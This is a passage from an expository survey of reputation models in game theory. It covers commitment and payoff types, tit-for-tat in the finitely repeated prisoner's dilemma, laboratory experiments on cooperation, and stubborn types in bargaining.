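where θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers think possible. The first factor is her Stackelberg payoff. The second is a multiplier below 1, which is 8/9 in the example. Pei also constructs a single equilibrium that gives every type nearly this much.

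| Lowest possible cost | Multiplier | Highest payoff of a seller with cost 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The highest limit payoff does not depend on the types' absolute or relative probabilities, as long as the low-cost type is possible. A low-cost type with a prior of one in a million raises the limit as much as one with a prior of one half, although the seller may need to be more patient to reach it.

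### Why the best type must sometimes shirk

If the low-cost seller always worked hard, the high-cost seller would reveal her cost the first time she shirked. She would earn at most 1 in that period and 0.4 on average afterwards, so if she is patient, her overall average would be far below 0.62. She can shirk repeatedly without revealing her cost only if the low-cost seller sometimes shirks too.

The low-cost seller cannot mix in every period either, as a Stackelberg commitment type would. To do so, she would have to be indifferent between always working hard and always shirking. The high-cost seller would then strictly prefer always shirking, so buyers would soon learn to expect low effort from her and stop trusting her, and she would earn almost nothing. Pei concludes that in the equilibria with the highest payoffs, no type repeats the same action or the same mixture forever.

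This casts some doubt on the mixing commitment types that guaranteed the quality firm a payoff of nearly 2.5. Pei shows that a rational type would mix in every period only if she were indifferent among all stage-game outcomes, and so did not care whether anyone trusted her.

In Pei's construction, both types mix in the early periods, but the low-cost seller is more likely to work hard. The probability buyers assign to the seller having a low cost stays above a fixed floor. Suppose the gap between this probability and the floor grows by 5 percent after high effort and shrinks by 5 percent after low effort. The seller then has to work hard in about 51.3 percent of periods to keep her reputation steady. With changes of 1 percent, she has to do so in only about 50.3 percent. So when buyers learn slowly, she can shirk almost half the time and rebuild her reputation after each lapse.

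This phase ends when the seller has used up the low effort that the equilibrium allows her, or when buyers become certain that her cost is low. From then on, she works hard whenever a buyer trusts her, but in some periods buyers don't trust her. Her payoffs from this later play offset any differences in what she earned earlier, so the low-cost seller is willing to mix.

### A higher ceiling, but no floor

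The formula gives the seller's payoff in her best equilibrium, but in the worst one she still gets 0. If buyers expect every type to shirk, they never trust her, and no type gets a chance to prove them wrong. Adding a commitment type would not remove this equilibrium because, as in the purchase game, buyers move first and learn nothing when they refuse.

The choice between commitment types and payoff types matters more when the players move simultaneously and everyone sees the seller's effort. A commitment type then works hard whatever buyers expect, and the record this creates is how it eliminated the quality firm's bad equilibria. A low-cost type whom nobody trusts has no reason to work hard, so she builds no such record. Pei notes that low effort and no trust in every period remains an equilibrium in this version too. Payoff types of this kind can therefore add good equilibria without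 removing the bad ones.

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, study a partly committed type. An honest firm decides strategically what effort to announce but always keeps its word, while an opportunistic firm can break its word. In one equilibrium, both firms always announce low effort and nobody buys, because customers would take a promise of high effort as a sign of opportunism. The honest firm has no reason to promise high effort, even though it would keep the promise, because nobody would believe it.

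The bad equilibrium disappears if there is a small chance in each period that only one level of effort is possible, whatever customers believe. The honest firm then sometimes has to announce high effort, so customers cannot treat that announcement as proof of opportunism. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this is enough to restore the payoff floor, so a patient firm of either type is sure of at least about its expected Stackelberg payoff.

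### Rational twins for commitment types

Changing the stage payoffs can easily produce a type that always takes the same action, but it is harder to produce one that responds to the other player, such as a type that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Weinstein and Yildiz do this by giving the type unusual beliefs about the stage payoffs. For any plan in a finitely repeated game, they construct a rational "twin" of the type committed to that plan. The plan is the twin's only rationalisable one, meaning the only one that survives the repeated deletion of plans that are not a best response to any belief about the others' surviving plans. The twin knows that his total payoff is the sum of his stage payoffs and that the stage game never changes.

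The twin's stage payoff has a small part and a large part. He gets the small part by taking one particular action, but he doesn't know at first which one. He gets the large part when the other player takes a rewarding action. He expects this reward in the last period if he has followed the plan until then, and thinks it less likely if he has not. In the last period he has no future reward to motivate him, but by then he has learned from the other player's moves which action earns the small part, and the plan prescribes that action.

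In a game with 20 periods, it is enough for the small part to be worth less than 1/39 of the total. If the twin left the plan, he would gain less than 19/39 from the small part over the first 19 periods but lose more than 19/39 in expected reward.

The twin's beliefs must also be consistent with a prior in which almost everyone is an ordinary player. Weinstein and Yildiz assume that the twin's own payoff is always zero when he faces an ordinary opponent. He thinks this case is by far the most likely, but every plan gives him the same payoff in it, so he chooses his plan based on the unlikely cases. If a commitment type had a prior of 1 percent, its twin could have a prior of almost exactly 1 percent, and all the other new types together only about one in ten thousand. Ordinary players then face the same uncertainty as before and have the same equilibrium strategies.

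The construction needs stage payoffs that differ substantially from the original ones. Weinstein and Yildiz prove this for stage games with a unique rationalisable outcome. If everyone knows that payoffs are within a certain fixed distance of the original ones, the only sequential equilibrium has that outcome in every period, however long the game is. In the quality firm's game, low effort earns 1 more than high effort. If every payoff is within 0.4 of its value in the table, low effort is still best for every type, and customers who expect it still prefer the standard product. Backward induction from a known last period then rules out high effort in every period.

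If Pei's game had a known last period, the same induction would rule out trust, since every type of seller prefers to shirk once a buyer trusts her. Small differences in cost can support a reputation only because the game has no fixed end.

Critics sometimes call commitment types "crazy", and the twins partly rebut this charge because a player can follow any fixed plan without being irrational. But the theorem justifies every plan equally, so it gives an analyst no reason to include one plan in the prior and leave out another. Fudenberg and Maskin's warning that different types can produce almost any outcome also applies to the twins. Anyone who finds a stubborn type hard to believe in will probably find its twin harder, because the twin has very intricate beliefs and does not know its own payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz leave open how far the result extends to players who know their own payoffs.

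### When hard work is bad news

The seller's private cost mattered to buyers only because it affected her effort. In Pei's model of interdependent values, the firm privately knows its fixed quality, which affects customers directly. A customer who trusts the firm gets 1 if quality and effort are both high, −1 if only one is, and −2 if neither is. A customer who doesn't trust it gets 0. The firm gets 2 when a customer trusts it, and high effort costs it 1 if its quality is high. A high-quality firm's commitment payoff from always choosing high effort is therefore 1.

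Suppose effort costs a low-quality firm no more than 1. Customers initially believe the firm has high quality with probability 0.99 and is committed with probability 0.001. A committed firm always works hard if its quality is high and never does if its quality is low. Pei describes an equilibrium in which the rational low-quality firm always works hard, while the rational high-quality firm usually shirks from the start. With these numbers, the high-quality firm works hard in the first period with probability of about 0.9 percent.

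If customers see high effort in the first period, the probability they assign to high quality falls from 99 to 50 percent. They are then certain that the firm will keep working hard, but trusting it is worth exactly 0 to them, and they trust it about half the time. The high-quality firm's later earnings just cover what it lost in the first period, when nobody trusted it, so it earns 0 overall, however patient it is.

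Pei's general condition compares the probability of the commitment type with that of rational types in other states. In this example, a patient high-quality firm is guaranteed its commitment payoff, whatever its payoff function, if the hard-working commitment type is more likely than the rational low-quality type, but it is about ten times less likely. Making all commitment types rarer lowers this ratio further, whereas it left Luo and Wolitzky's salience index unchanged. Their index could leave out the rational type, but Pei's condition can't, because a rational firm may produce the same record as the commitment type and still call for a different response from customers.

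Supermodular payoffs, as in the earlier example where effort cost a low-quality firm 4/3, remove the problem if customers start out optimistic about quality. If always working hard is then optimal for the low-quality firm, it is strictly optimal for the high-quality firm, so an unbroken record of hard work cannot be bad news about quality. In some equilibria neither firm always works hard, and effort can be bad news for a while. Pei proves that even then customers never come to think low quality is more likely than high quality as long as the record is unbroken.

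If customers start out pessimistic and commitment types are rare, the firm's behaviour is unique. Suppose customers initially assign a 40 percent probability to high quality. The high-quality firm always works hard. The low-quality firm works hard forever with a probability of about two thirds and otherwise never does. Hard work in the first period therefore raises the probability of high quality to one half, and customers trust the firm two thirds of the time on average. The high-quality firm earns 1/3 and the low-quality firm earns 0. A firm that stops working hard loses its customers for good, so it cannot alternate between good and bad periods as the ordinary quality firm could.

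### Why mixed commitments are more fragile

A commitment type that always takes the same action has an advantage when customers must also learn about the state. Each time they see that action, no rational type can become more likely relative to the commitment type, because the commitment type was certain to take it. *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions* (Pei, 2021) shows that when the commitment type mixes, every action in the mixture may make some rational type more likely relative to the commitment type.

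Pei's example, with slightly different numbers, has a normal state and two unusual ones. In the normal state, customers want the firm's good product if it works hard. In each unusual state, they prefer a different mediocre product. The commitment type exists only in the normal state, and the rational firm in each unusual state is twice as likely as the commitment type. If the commitment type always works hard, customers who expect hard work give up the good product only if the rational firm in one of the unusual states is at least three times as likely as the commitment type. Hard work cannot raise this ratio above its starting value of two, so a patient firm in the normal state is guaranteed its commitment payoff of 1.

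Now suppose the commitment type works hard 80 percent of the time and makes an intermediate effort otherwise. This would be worth 1.2 to the firm if customers believed it, but their threshold falls from 3 to 2.3. In one equilibrium, the first rival starts with high effort and the second with intermediate effort. High effort raises the first rival's odds against the commitment type from 2 to 2.5, and intermediate effort raises the second rival's from 2 to 10. Both exceed the threshold, so customers switch to a mediocre product. From then on, the remaining rival uses the same mixture as the commitment type, so customers learn nothing more. The rational firm in the normal state makes low effort throughout and earns 1/2. The closer the rivals' initial odds are to 3, the smaller the share of intermediate effort that can produce this outcome.

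Pei therefore needs a stricter condition for mixed commitments. Let χ be the sum, over all rivals, of each rival's odds divided by the threshold at which that rival alone would change customers' minds. If χ is below 1, a patient firm is sure of its commitment payoff. In the example χ is 1.74, but it would be 0.87 if each rival were only as likely as the commitment type.

Even then, the firm can't rely on copying the mixture at random, because an unlucky series of actions could make customers too confident in one of the rivals. It has to avoid actions that would be too damaging at a given moment, while keeping its overall frequencies close to 80 and 20 percent. If customers see only noisy signals of effort, the firm cannot control the evidence this way. Pei then guarantees a patient firm

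(1 − χ) × commitment payoff + χ × worst payoff,

where the worst payoff is what the mixture earns against the least favourable response. With χ at 0.87, the commitment payoff has a weight of only 13 percent. Luo and Wolitzky's bound has the same form, with β in place of 1 − χ, but the rivals that lower β are commitment types, while those that raise χ are rational firms in other states.

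## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: different focal types select different outcomes

In most of the games so far, each opponent played once and cared only about what the long-run player would do in that round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players stay for the whole game and look ahead, so a commitment type can matter because of how it reacts to the other player as well as what it does.

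Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, study a game with a known number of rounds, in which each player's payoff is the sum over all rounds. One of their examples has these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 1.5 |
| Player 1 defects | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

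In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. If everyone knows that both players are rational, backward induction from the last round implies that both defect in every round. Each player then earns 0, which is also the minmax payoff, although mutual cooperation would earn each 1 per round.

### Types that change nothing

Suppose player 1 may be a type that always cooperates. Backward induction still leads player 2 and a rational player 1 to defect in every round, because this type would never punish player 2 for defecting. A type that always defects also gives player 2 no reason to cooperate.

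Kreps and colleagues state a more general result: if the only doubt concerns one player's stage payoffs, the only sequential equilibrium has defection throughout.

### Why tit-for-tat works

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose player 2 assigns probability 0.1 to player 1 being this type. Weinstein and Yildiz's construction could supply a rational type that plays the same way. The proof uses bounds on payoffs because the equilibria are very complicated near the end of the game.

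If player 1 ever does something that tit-for-tat would not do, everyone knows she is rational. Both players then defect for the rest of the game and earn 0. So a rational player 1 always defects after player 2 has defected, since cooperating would lower her payoff today and reveal her type.

Let n be the number of rounds left. If player 2 cooperated in the previous round, he can keep cooperating until player 1 first defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. This earns him n against tit-for-tat and at worst −1 against a rational player 1, so he can expect at least 0.1n − 1. If he defected in the previous round, he must first cooperate once while she punishes him, and he can expect at least 0.1(n − 1) − 2.

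Player 1 can copy tit-for-tat, and player 2 does no worse if she does. A player using tit-for-tat defects in the round after each defection by her opponent, so the two players' total payoffs never differ by more than 2.5, the gap created when only one of them defects in a round. Player 1 therefore earns at least 0.1(n − 1) − 4.5 by copying tit-for-tat.

Now suppose player 2 has just cooperated. If player 1 defects, she earns at most 1.5 today and nothing afterwards. If she cooperates, she loses at most 1 today and can expect at least 0.1(n − 2) − 4.5 from the next round on. Cooperating is better if

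0.1(n − 2) − 5.5 > 1.5,

that is, if more than 72 rounds are left. Until then the rational player 1 behaves exactly like tit-for-tat, and player 2 learns nothing about her type.

Player 2 might still defect early, but it is expensive. One defection followed by a return to cooperation earns him 1.5 and then −1, instead of 1 and 1. In a longer run of defections, he earns 0 in each extra round instead of 1. Each early defection therefore costs him at least 1 on average. Since he could secure all but about 73 of the payoff from full cooperation, Kreps and colleagues can show that he defects fewer than 82 times before the last 72 rounds. Player 1 answers each of these defections with one of her own. The number of rounds in which anyone defects is therefore below

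72 + 2 × 82 = 236,

however long the game is. In a game of 10,000 rounds, both players cooperate in more than 97 percent of them.

In general, let a be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, b the payoff from cooperating with a defector, and μ the prior on tit-for-tat. The final stretch has (2a − 4b + 2μ)/μ rounds, and player 2 defects fewer than

(2a − 5b + 2μ) / (μ × min{2 − a − b, 1})

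times before it. With a prior of 0.01, the total rises to 2,306. It grows roughly tenfold each time the prior falls tenfold, whereas the chain store lost only ten more entrants when its prior fell a thousandfold. Some of this difference may come from the proof, because the limits are loose. If we leave out equilibria that another equilibrium improves on for both players, nobody defects before the last 73 rounds in the example. The same formula gives ten rounds if player 1 is certain to be tit-for-tat, although player 2 should then defect only in the last one.

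Player 2 need not actually doubt that player 1 is rational. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which he knows she is rational, but she is not sure that he knows. She plays tit-for-tat hoping to deceive him, and he pretends to be deceived because he benefits from doing so.

They also consider a second kind of doubt, in which each player thinks the other may prefer cooperating with a cooperator to defecting against one. This doubt allows an equilibrium with cooperation until the last few rounds, but it doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both always defect. Pei's low-cost sellers likewise added good equilibria without ruling out the bad ones.

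### Choosing the type and choosing the outcome

Tit-for-tat treats both players alike. Suppose we replace it with a pattern that favours player 1. In every third round, player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, and in the other rounds both cooperate. Each player has a 1 percent chance of being a type that follows their part of this pattern until somebody departs from it, and then defects forever. The pattern gives player 1 an average payoff of 1.17 per round and player 2 an average of 0.33.

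Once somebody departs from the pattern, both players defect and earn 0, so player 2 gains at most 1.5 by departing. If he stays, he has at least a 1 percent chance of receiving about a third of a point per round until the end, and otherwise he loses at most 2. Staying is better as long as more than about 1,050 rounds are left, and player 1 has even more reason to stay. Every sequential equilibrium therefore follows the pattern until about that many rounds remain, so in a long game the average payoffs are close to 1.17 for player 1 and 0.33 for player 2. Reversing the roles in the pattern reverses these payoffs.

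This type is an example of one that Fudenberg and Maskin use for any target that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection already holds both players to their minmax payoffs, so the simple type is enough. Other games may need harsher threats, and a rational player would not carry these out near the end. For two-player games, Fudenberg and Maskin construct a type whose behaviour has three phases:

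- For most of the game, it plays towards the target. After any deviation, both players minmax each other for a fixed number of periods and then return to the target.
- In a transitional phase, it finishes any punishment already under way but does not react to new deviations.
- In the last phase, it plays a stage-game Nash equilibrium, unless only its opponent deviated in the transitional phase. In that case it minmaxes the opponent until the end.

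The type carries out the last threat regardless of its payoff, so backward induction does not eliminate the threat. The last two phases have a fixed length, so the first fills almost all of a long enough game. Fudenberg and Maskin can therefore approximate any feasible payoffs above minmax, however small the probability of the type.

This is a serious objection to using commitment types for equilibrium selection. Without them, the game has one outcome, defection in every round. If an analyst adds a type with a probability too small to measure, the prediction becomes equal cooperation or a split that favours one side, depending on the type. The small probability strengthens the objection, because hardly any evidence could rule the type out. On this view, tit-for-tat does not explain cooperation, because the analyst produced it by putting a cooperative player into the model.

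One reply, suggested by Fudenberg and Maskin, is to argue for or against an equilibrium according to the kind of irrationality it requires. Tit-for-tat is easy to describe and treats the players equally, while the other type requires a schedule of permitted betrayals. Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, goes further by deriving the uncertainty about tit-for-tat from an evolutionary model instead of assuming it.

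Another reply is to allow many types at once and see which predictions still hold. This worked for the quality firm, where the bound held for any prior that included the Stackelberg type. It also works in some games between two long-run players. In *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games* (Rasmusen, 2017), two players each choose a number from 0 to 100 in every round. They do better by matching on a higher number and lose if they don't match. With a small probability, a player can only ever choose one number, which may be anywhere in the range.

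Suppose both players plan to choose 5 in each of 20 rounds, earning 5 each time, and a mismatch gives a payoff of −500. If one of them switches to 100 in the first round, the other concludes that she will always choose 100 and does the same from then on. She earns −500 once and 100 in each of the other 19 rounds, a total of 1,400 instead of 100. Rasmusen proves that as the game gets longer, the average payoff approaches 100 in every pure-strategy equilibrium. Players choose to imitate the type that always plays 100 because it is the best one for them, even though the prior does not favour it.

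Both of Rasmusen's players want to coordinate on 100. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, player 1 would like to imitate the type that lets her defect every third round, and player 2 would like to imitate its mirror image. Including both types in the prior does not determine which player gets the outcome she prefers.

### A patient opponent

The quality firm's result also relied on customers who had no future dealings with the firm. Suppose instead the firm sells to a single customer who stays forever. If the firm works hard, the customer gets 3 from the customised product and 2 from the standard one. If it shirks, he gets 0 and 1 respectively. The prior probability is 0.1 percent for the Stackelberg type, which always works hard, and 1 percent for another type that works hard until the customer first buys the customised product and then shirks forever.

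In one equilibrium, the rational firm always shirks. If the customer sees high effort, he knows he faces one of the two commitment types, and the rival is ten times as likely. He can earn 2 per period by buying the standard product forever. If he tries the customised product, he earns 3 once, but after that he expects to average only about 1.18. If his discount factor is above about 0.55, he never tries it. A rational firm that always worked hard would therefore earn 0 in every period, so it shirks and earns 1, however patient it is.

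A short-run customer would buy the customised product as soon as he expected high effort, which would expose the rival. A patient customer accepts a loss every day because he fears a reaction that the Stackelberg type would never have. He could also accept the loss if he hoped the firm might eventually reward him for holding out. Wolitzky explains that the firm can convince him that it will keep working hard, but not that it would do so if he changed his behaviour. The problem remains even if the firm is much more patient than he is.

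The relative probability of the two types matters here too, even though the customer sees every effort choice. If he is very patient, he tries the customised product only if the Stackelberg type has more than half of the two types' combined probability. The rival type behaves differently from the Stackelberg type only after he buys that product, so its share of that probability never changes while he avoids it.

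*Reputation in perturbed repeated games* (Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas, 1996) gives a bound that holds whatever other types are in the prior. A patient opponent may respond poorly to the committed action, but he will not accept less than his minmax payoff in the long run. The player who imitates the type can therefore count on the payoff from the committed action against the response that is worst for her among those that give him at least his minmax payoff. The bound requires her to be much more patient than he is.

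For the quality firm, the bound is 0, which adds nothing because the firm can always get its minmax payoff of 1. The customer's minmax payoff is also 1. He gets 2 from buying the standard product from a hard-working firm, so he can be willing to do it forever, and the firm then earns 0. The chain store does much better against a single long-run competitor. In Selten's game, a competitor facing a chain store that always fights gets 0 by entering and 1, his minmax payoff, by staying out. No punishment can hold him below 1, so he must eventually stay out nearly all the time, and the chain store gets its full Stackelberg payoff of 5.

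Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas show that their bound is tight and that history-dependent commitment strategies of finite complexity, such as tit-for-tat, cannot improve it. Tit-for-tat therefore seems to guarantee no payoff above 0 in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma where any other types are possible.

Further assumptions can restore the higher payoff. Wolitzky reports that noise is enough if any action can produce any public signal, because the opponent then also learns how the other player reacts to unexpected moves. A commitment type that punishes the opponent for failing to best respond can also restore the higher payoff.

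### Equally patient players

When both players are equally patient, reputation can fail to guarantee high payoffs even if they want the same thing. Suppose each earns 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to B. Wolitzky reports a theorem by Cripps and Thomas showing that patient players can still both earn almost nothing in equilibrium.

*Reputation with Long Run Players* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2008) explains the construction for a similar game in which only player 1 may be committed. The rational player 1 nearly always chooses B but occasionally does not, so each choice of B adds very little to her reputation. If player 2 chose B when she did not, play would move to an equilibrium that is bad for him. He therefore avoids B for a long time, and this delay accounts for almost all of the discounted payoff.

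This threat fails if player 1 sees player 2's move before she makes her own. Once he has chosen B, she can earn 1 and improve her reputation by choosing B too, and she would have to give up both to punish him. Atakan and Ekmekci therefore assume that players move one at a time within each round and see all earlier moves. For a class of such games, they prove that a patient player who may be the Stackelberg type gets the highest payoff that leaves her opponent at least his minmax payoff. This holds in every perfect equilibrium, but it needs two further conditions.

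The first condition is that either this best outcome for player 1 gives player 2 strictly more than his minmax payoff, or player 1 has an action that holds him to his minmax payoff and earns her the highest payoff whenever he best responds. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition, even with sequential moves. Player 1's highest payoff there is 1.25, which she gets by betraying player 2 in half of the rounds. This leaves him with exactly 0, his minmax payoff, and no single action earns her 1.25 when he best responds.

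The second condition is that the total probability of the other commitment types approaches zero while that of the Stackelberg type stays fixed. They can have any probability, however, if they are "uniformly learnable", which means roughly that the opponent keeps receiving enough evidence to distinguish them from the Stackelberg type. The firm that shirks after the first customised purchase would not be uniformly learnable, because a customer who never buys the customised product never gets evidence about whether the firm would shirk.

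Their Stackelberg type has something in common with tit-for-tat. If the opponent denies it its best payoff, it minmaxes him for just long enough to make this unprofitable, and then returns to its usual action. (When both players may be such types, they fight a war of attrition, as the stubborn bargainers of the next section do.)

### Experiments with tit-for-tat partners

Experimenters can use a computer to control the probability that a subject faces a tit-for-tat partner. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller (1993) had four groups of subjects make 200 choices each. The Strangers played 200 single games with changing partners, while the other three groups played 20 games of ten rounds. The Partners always faced another person for all ten rounds. Of the remaining two groups, one had a 50 percent chance of facing a computer that played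 tit-for-tat, and the other had a 0.1 percent chance.

*Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reports that in almost all rounds, subjects with a 50 percent chance of a computer opponent cooperated most, followed by the Partners, the 0.1 percent group and the Strangers. The difference between the Partners and the 0.1 percent group was not statistically significant. By the end of the session, cooperation in all three ten-round groups started above 60 percent, stayed above 50 percent for at least six rounds and fell below 10 percent in the last round. The Strangers cooperated less than 30 percent of the time in their last ten games.

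The ordering supports the theory, but the 0.1 percent group cooperated far too much for the announced probability to explain. On the scale used above, subjects earned 2.67 by defecting against a cooperator and −1.33 by cooperating with a defector. With these payoffs, a rational subject cooperates in round nine only if they believe there is at least a 4/7 chance that their partner is tit-for-tat. If nobody would cooperate in round nine, nobody would have a reason to do so earlier. The belief therefore has to rise from 0.1 percent to 57 percent in eight rounds. For that to happen, subjects must expect a partner who has always cooperated to do so again only about 45 percent of the time. The actual cooperation rates were higher than this for at least six rounds, even though they include subjects whose partners had already defected.

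The subjects must have brought other beliefs or motives to the game, as they did in Camerer and Weigelt's lending game. Andreoni and Miller point to the Strangers, who could not build reputations but still cooperated to some extent through 200 games. They conclude that a significant number of people really are altruistic.

Two other experiments from the same period were less favourable to the theory. *Conjecture, Uncertainty, and Cooperation in Prisoners-Dilemma Games* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied both kinds of doubt that Kreps and colleagues had proposed. Either kind increased cooperation only in fairly restricted situations, and subjects cooperated more when they were certain of their opponents' payoffs. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) compared single games with ten-round games and estimated that 12 to 13 percent of subjects were altruists. Altruism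 could explain cooperation in the single games but not the higher rates in the ten-round games. Reputation could not explain any cooperation in the single games, and cooperation in the ten-round games declined more slowly than the reputation model predicts.

Later work also casts doubt on the reputation mechanism. Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cox and colleagues showed first movers in a sequential game how their partners had behaved in an earlier experiment. This should have lowered cooperation by reducing the uncertainty that reputation depends on, but cooperation rose. Cox and colleagues attribute the rise to players who plan to follow tit-for-tat until a certain round and then defect, without considering that their partners may plan the same.

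Experience can make players defect later or earlier. In two of Andreoni and Miller's groups, the first defection moved from before round two to after round five as subjects played more games. In a much longer experiment by Mao and colleagues, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection moved earlier, but cooperation mostly stabilised after the first week because about 40 percent of the subjects cooperated until their partner defected, even when this cost them money.

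These conditional cooperators make a tit-for-tat type less arbitrary than Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem suggests. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked subjects directly for their strategies in a game with no fixed last round. With experience, subjects moved towards three strategies: tit-for-tat, permanent defection after the first betrayal, and defection from the start. An analyst could use such evidence to choose the types in the prior. However, the evidence comes from a different version of the game and doesn't establish how much weight each type should have.

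## Bargaining: equal splits, stubborn types and relative reputations

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, different commitment types could lead two patient players to almost any outcome. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, found a unique equilibrium outcome in bargaining over a fixed sum, even though both players again look ahead and want to pass for types that suit them. A bargainer can end the game by accepting the other side's demand, and nobody can punish her afterwards, so the threats that support many equilibria in repeated games are not available.

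### Holding out

Two players divide a surplus of 1. Each may be a stubborn type, a commitment type that always demands the same share and rejects anything less. A rational player chooses which stubborn type to imitate. If the two demands add up to more than 1, both players hold out until one concedes by accepting the other's demand.

A rational player could also propose a compromise, but this would reveal that she is rational, because a stubborn type never changes its demand. Abreu and Gul build on an argument from Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook that, if offers are frequent, a player known to be rational gives in almost at once to an opponent who may be stubborn. Proposing a compromise is therefore no better than conceding. They prove that the rules about who makes offers and when hardly affect the outcome, as long as both sides can make offers often. These rules have a large effect in Ariel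 Rubinstein's 1982 model, which has no stubborn types. For example, if one of two equally patient players takes two seconds to make a counteroffer and the other takes one, the faster player gets two thirds.

Suppose that each side demands 0.6, so a player who concedes gets 0.4. Both discount the future at a rate r of 1 percent a day. Waiting one more day costs a player 1 percent of 0.4, or 0.004, and gains her 0.2 if the other side concedes that day. She is indifferent between waiting and conceding if the other side concedes with a probability of 0.004/0.2, or 2 percent a day. If both sides demand α, this rate is

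λ = r(1 − α) / (2α − 1).

Each side must concede at this rate. If one side conceded faster, the other would strictly prefer to wait, and if it conceded more slowly, the other would give in immediately.

Only rational players concede, so a player looks more stubborn the longer she holds out. If her opponent expects her to concede at rate λ per day, then by Bayes' rule her reputation, the probability that she is stubborn, grows from z to ze^(λt) after t days of holding out. At a rate of 2 percent a day, a reputation of 0.02 takes about 196 days to reach 1, and a reputation of 0.01 takes about 230 days.

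In equilibrium, both reputations must reach 1 on the same day. Suppose the stronger side's reputation reached 1 first, on day 196. Her opponent, if rational, would then be sure she was stubborn and would concede that day. Expecting this, she would not concede just before day 196, but the equilibrium requires her to keep conceding at 2 percent a day until then.

The weaker side therefore has to catch up at the start, by conceding immediately with some probability F. If he does not concede, his reputation jumps from z_j to z_j/(1 − F). Setting this equal to the stronger side's reputation, z_i, gives

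F = 1 − z_j/z_i.

With priors of 0.02 and 0.01, the weaker side concedes immediately with probability 1/2, and the stronger side gets 0.6. Otherwise both sides start waiting, and the stronger side's expected payoff is 0.4 because she is willing to concede at once. Her overall expected payoff is therefore 0.5, and the weaker side's is 0.4. Delay destroys the remaining 0.1 of the surplus.

| Priors of the stronger and weaker sides | Chance of immediate concession | Stronger side's payoff | Weaker side's payoff | Day when both reputations reach 1 |
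|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.02 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 196 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 196 |
| 0.0002 and 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 426 |
| 0.02 and 0.0001 | 0.995 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 196 |

Dividing both priors by 100 does not change the payoffs, but if only the weaker side's prior is divided by 100, that side gives in almost every time. The later end date in the third row does not lower the players' payoffs, because few disputes last that long. When each side concedes at a rate of 2 percent a day, the average wait is about 25 days.

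Only relative weight matters here. The ratio compares two players who may each be stubborn, whereas Luo and Wolitzky's salience index compares several commitment types of one player.

### Why moderate demands win

The ratio between the players is decisive only because both concede at the same rate. With different demands and discount rates, player i concedes at the rate

r_j(1 − α_i) / (α_i + α_j − 1).

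Suppose the stronger player demands 0.7 instead of 0.6. Her opponent would get only 0.3 by conceding, so he loses less by waiting, and a 1 percent daily chance that she will concede is enough to keep him waiting. He has to concede at 1.33 percent a day to keep her waiting. Her reputation therefore grows more slowly than his. It starts at 0.02 and would take 391 days to reach 1, while his starts at 0.01 and would take 345. Although she is twice as likely to be stubborn, she is the weaker side and concedes immediately with probability 0.37. This probability rises to 0.80 if we divide both priors by 100, and to 0.94 if we divide them by 100 again. Reputations take longer to build when the priors are smaller, so their growth rates matter more compared with their starting values.

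Abreu and Gul prove a general result for priors that approach zero at the same rate. If stubborn types with a wide enough range of demands are possible, player i's payoff approaches

r_j / (r_i + r_j).

Equally patient players get half each, and a player who is twice as patient as her opponent gets two thirds. A player can secure half by demanding half, because an equally patient opponent who demands more builds a reputation more slowly and almost always concedes at once. Delay also disappears in the limit. These results do not depend on the ratio between the players' priors or on how common each demand is among stubborn types, as long as some of them demand about half. The ratio mattered when both sides demanded 0.6, even for tiny priors, but only because the two concession rates were exactly equal.

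However, the priors may have to be extremely small before this limit is a good guide. Suppose one side demands 0.5 and the other 0.6, and that, given these demands, the first side is a tenth as likely to be stubborn as the second. The first side then has the advantage only if the second's probability of being stubborn is below one in 10,000. If the first side is a thousandth as likely, this threshold falls to one in a trillion. With realistic priors, the outcome may therefore depend heavily on how common the equal-split type is compared with greedier ones.

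### One reputation in two disputes

A government or a firm often bargains with several opponents who watch each other's negotiations. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, study a central player, C, who bargains with A and B at the same time. C is either stubborn in both disputes or rational in both, and everyone sees every concession. If she concedes to one opponent, she reveals that she is rational, so she must also concede to the other immediately.

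Suppose each dispute is worth 1, and every player insists on 0.6 and discounts at 1 percent a day. A is stubborn with probability 0.08, C with probability 0.02 and B with probability 0.01. If the two disputes were separate, C would be the weaker side against A and the stronger side against B.

| Player | Prior on being stubborn | Payoff with separate disputes | Payoff with one reputation for C |
|---|---|---|---|
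| A | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A's reputation is so strong that he can begin by waiting. C can get 0.8 by conceding in both disputes, so she loses 0.008 for each day she waits. She gains only 0.2 if B concedes, because she still has to deal with A. B must therefore concede at a rate of 4 percent a day to keep her waiting, which is twice the rate in a separate dispute, and his reputation grows twice as fast.

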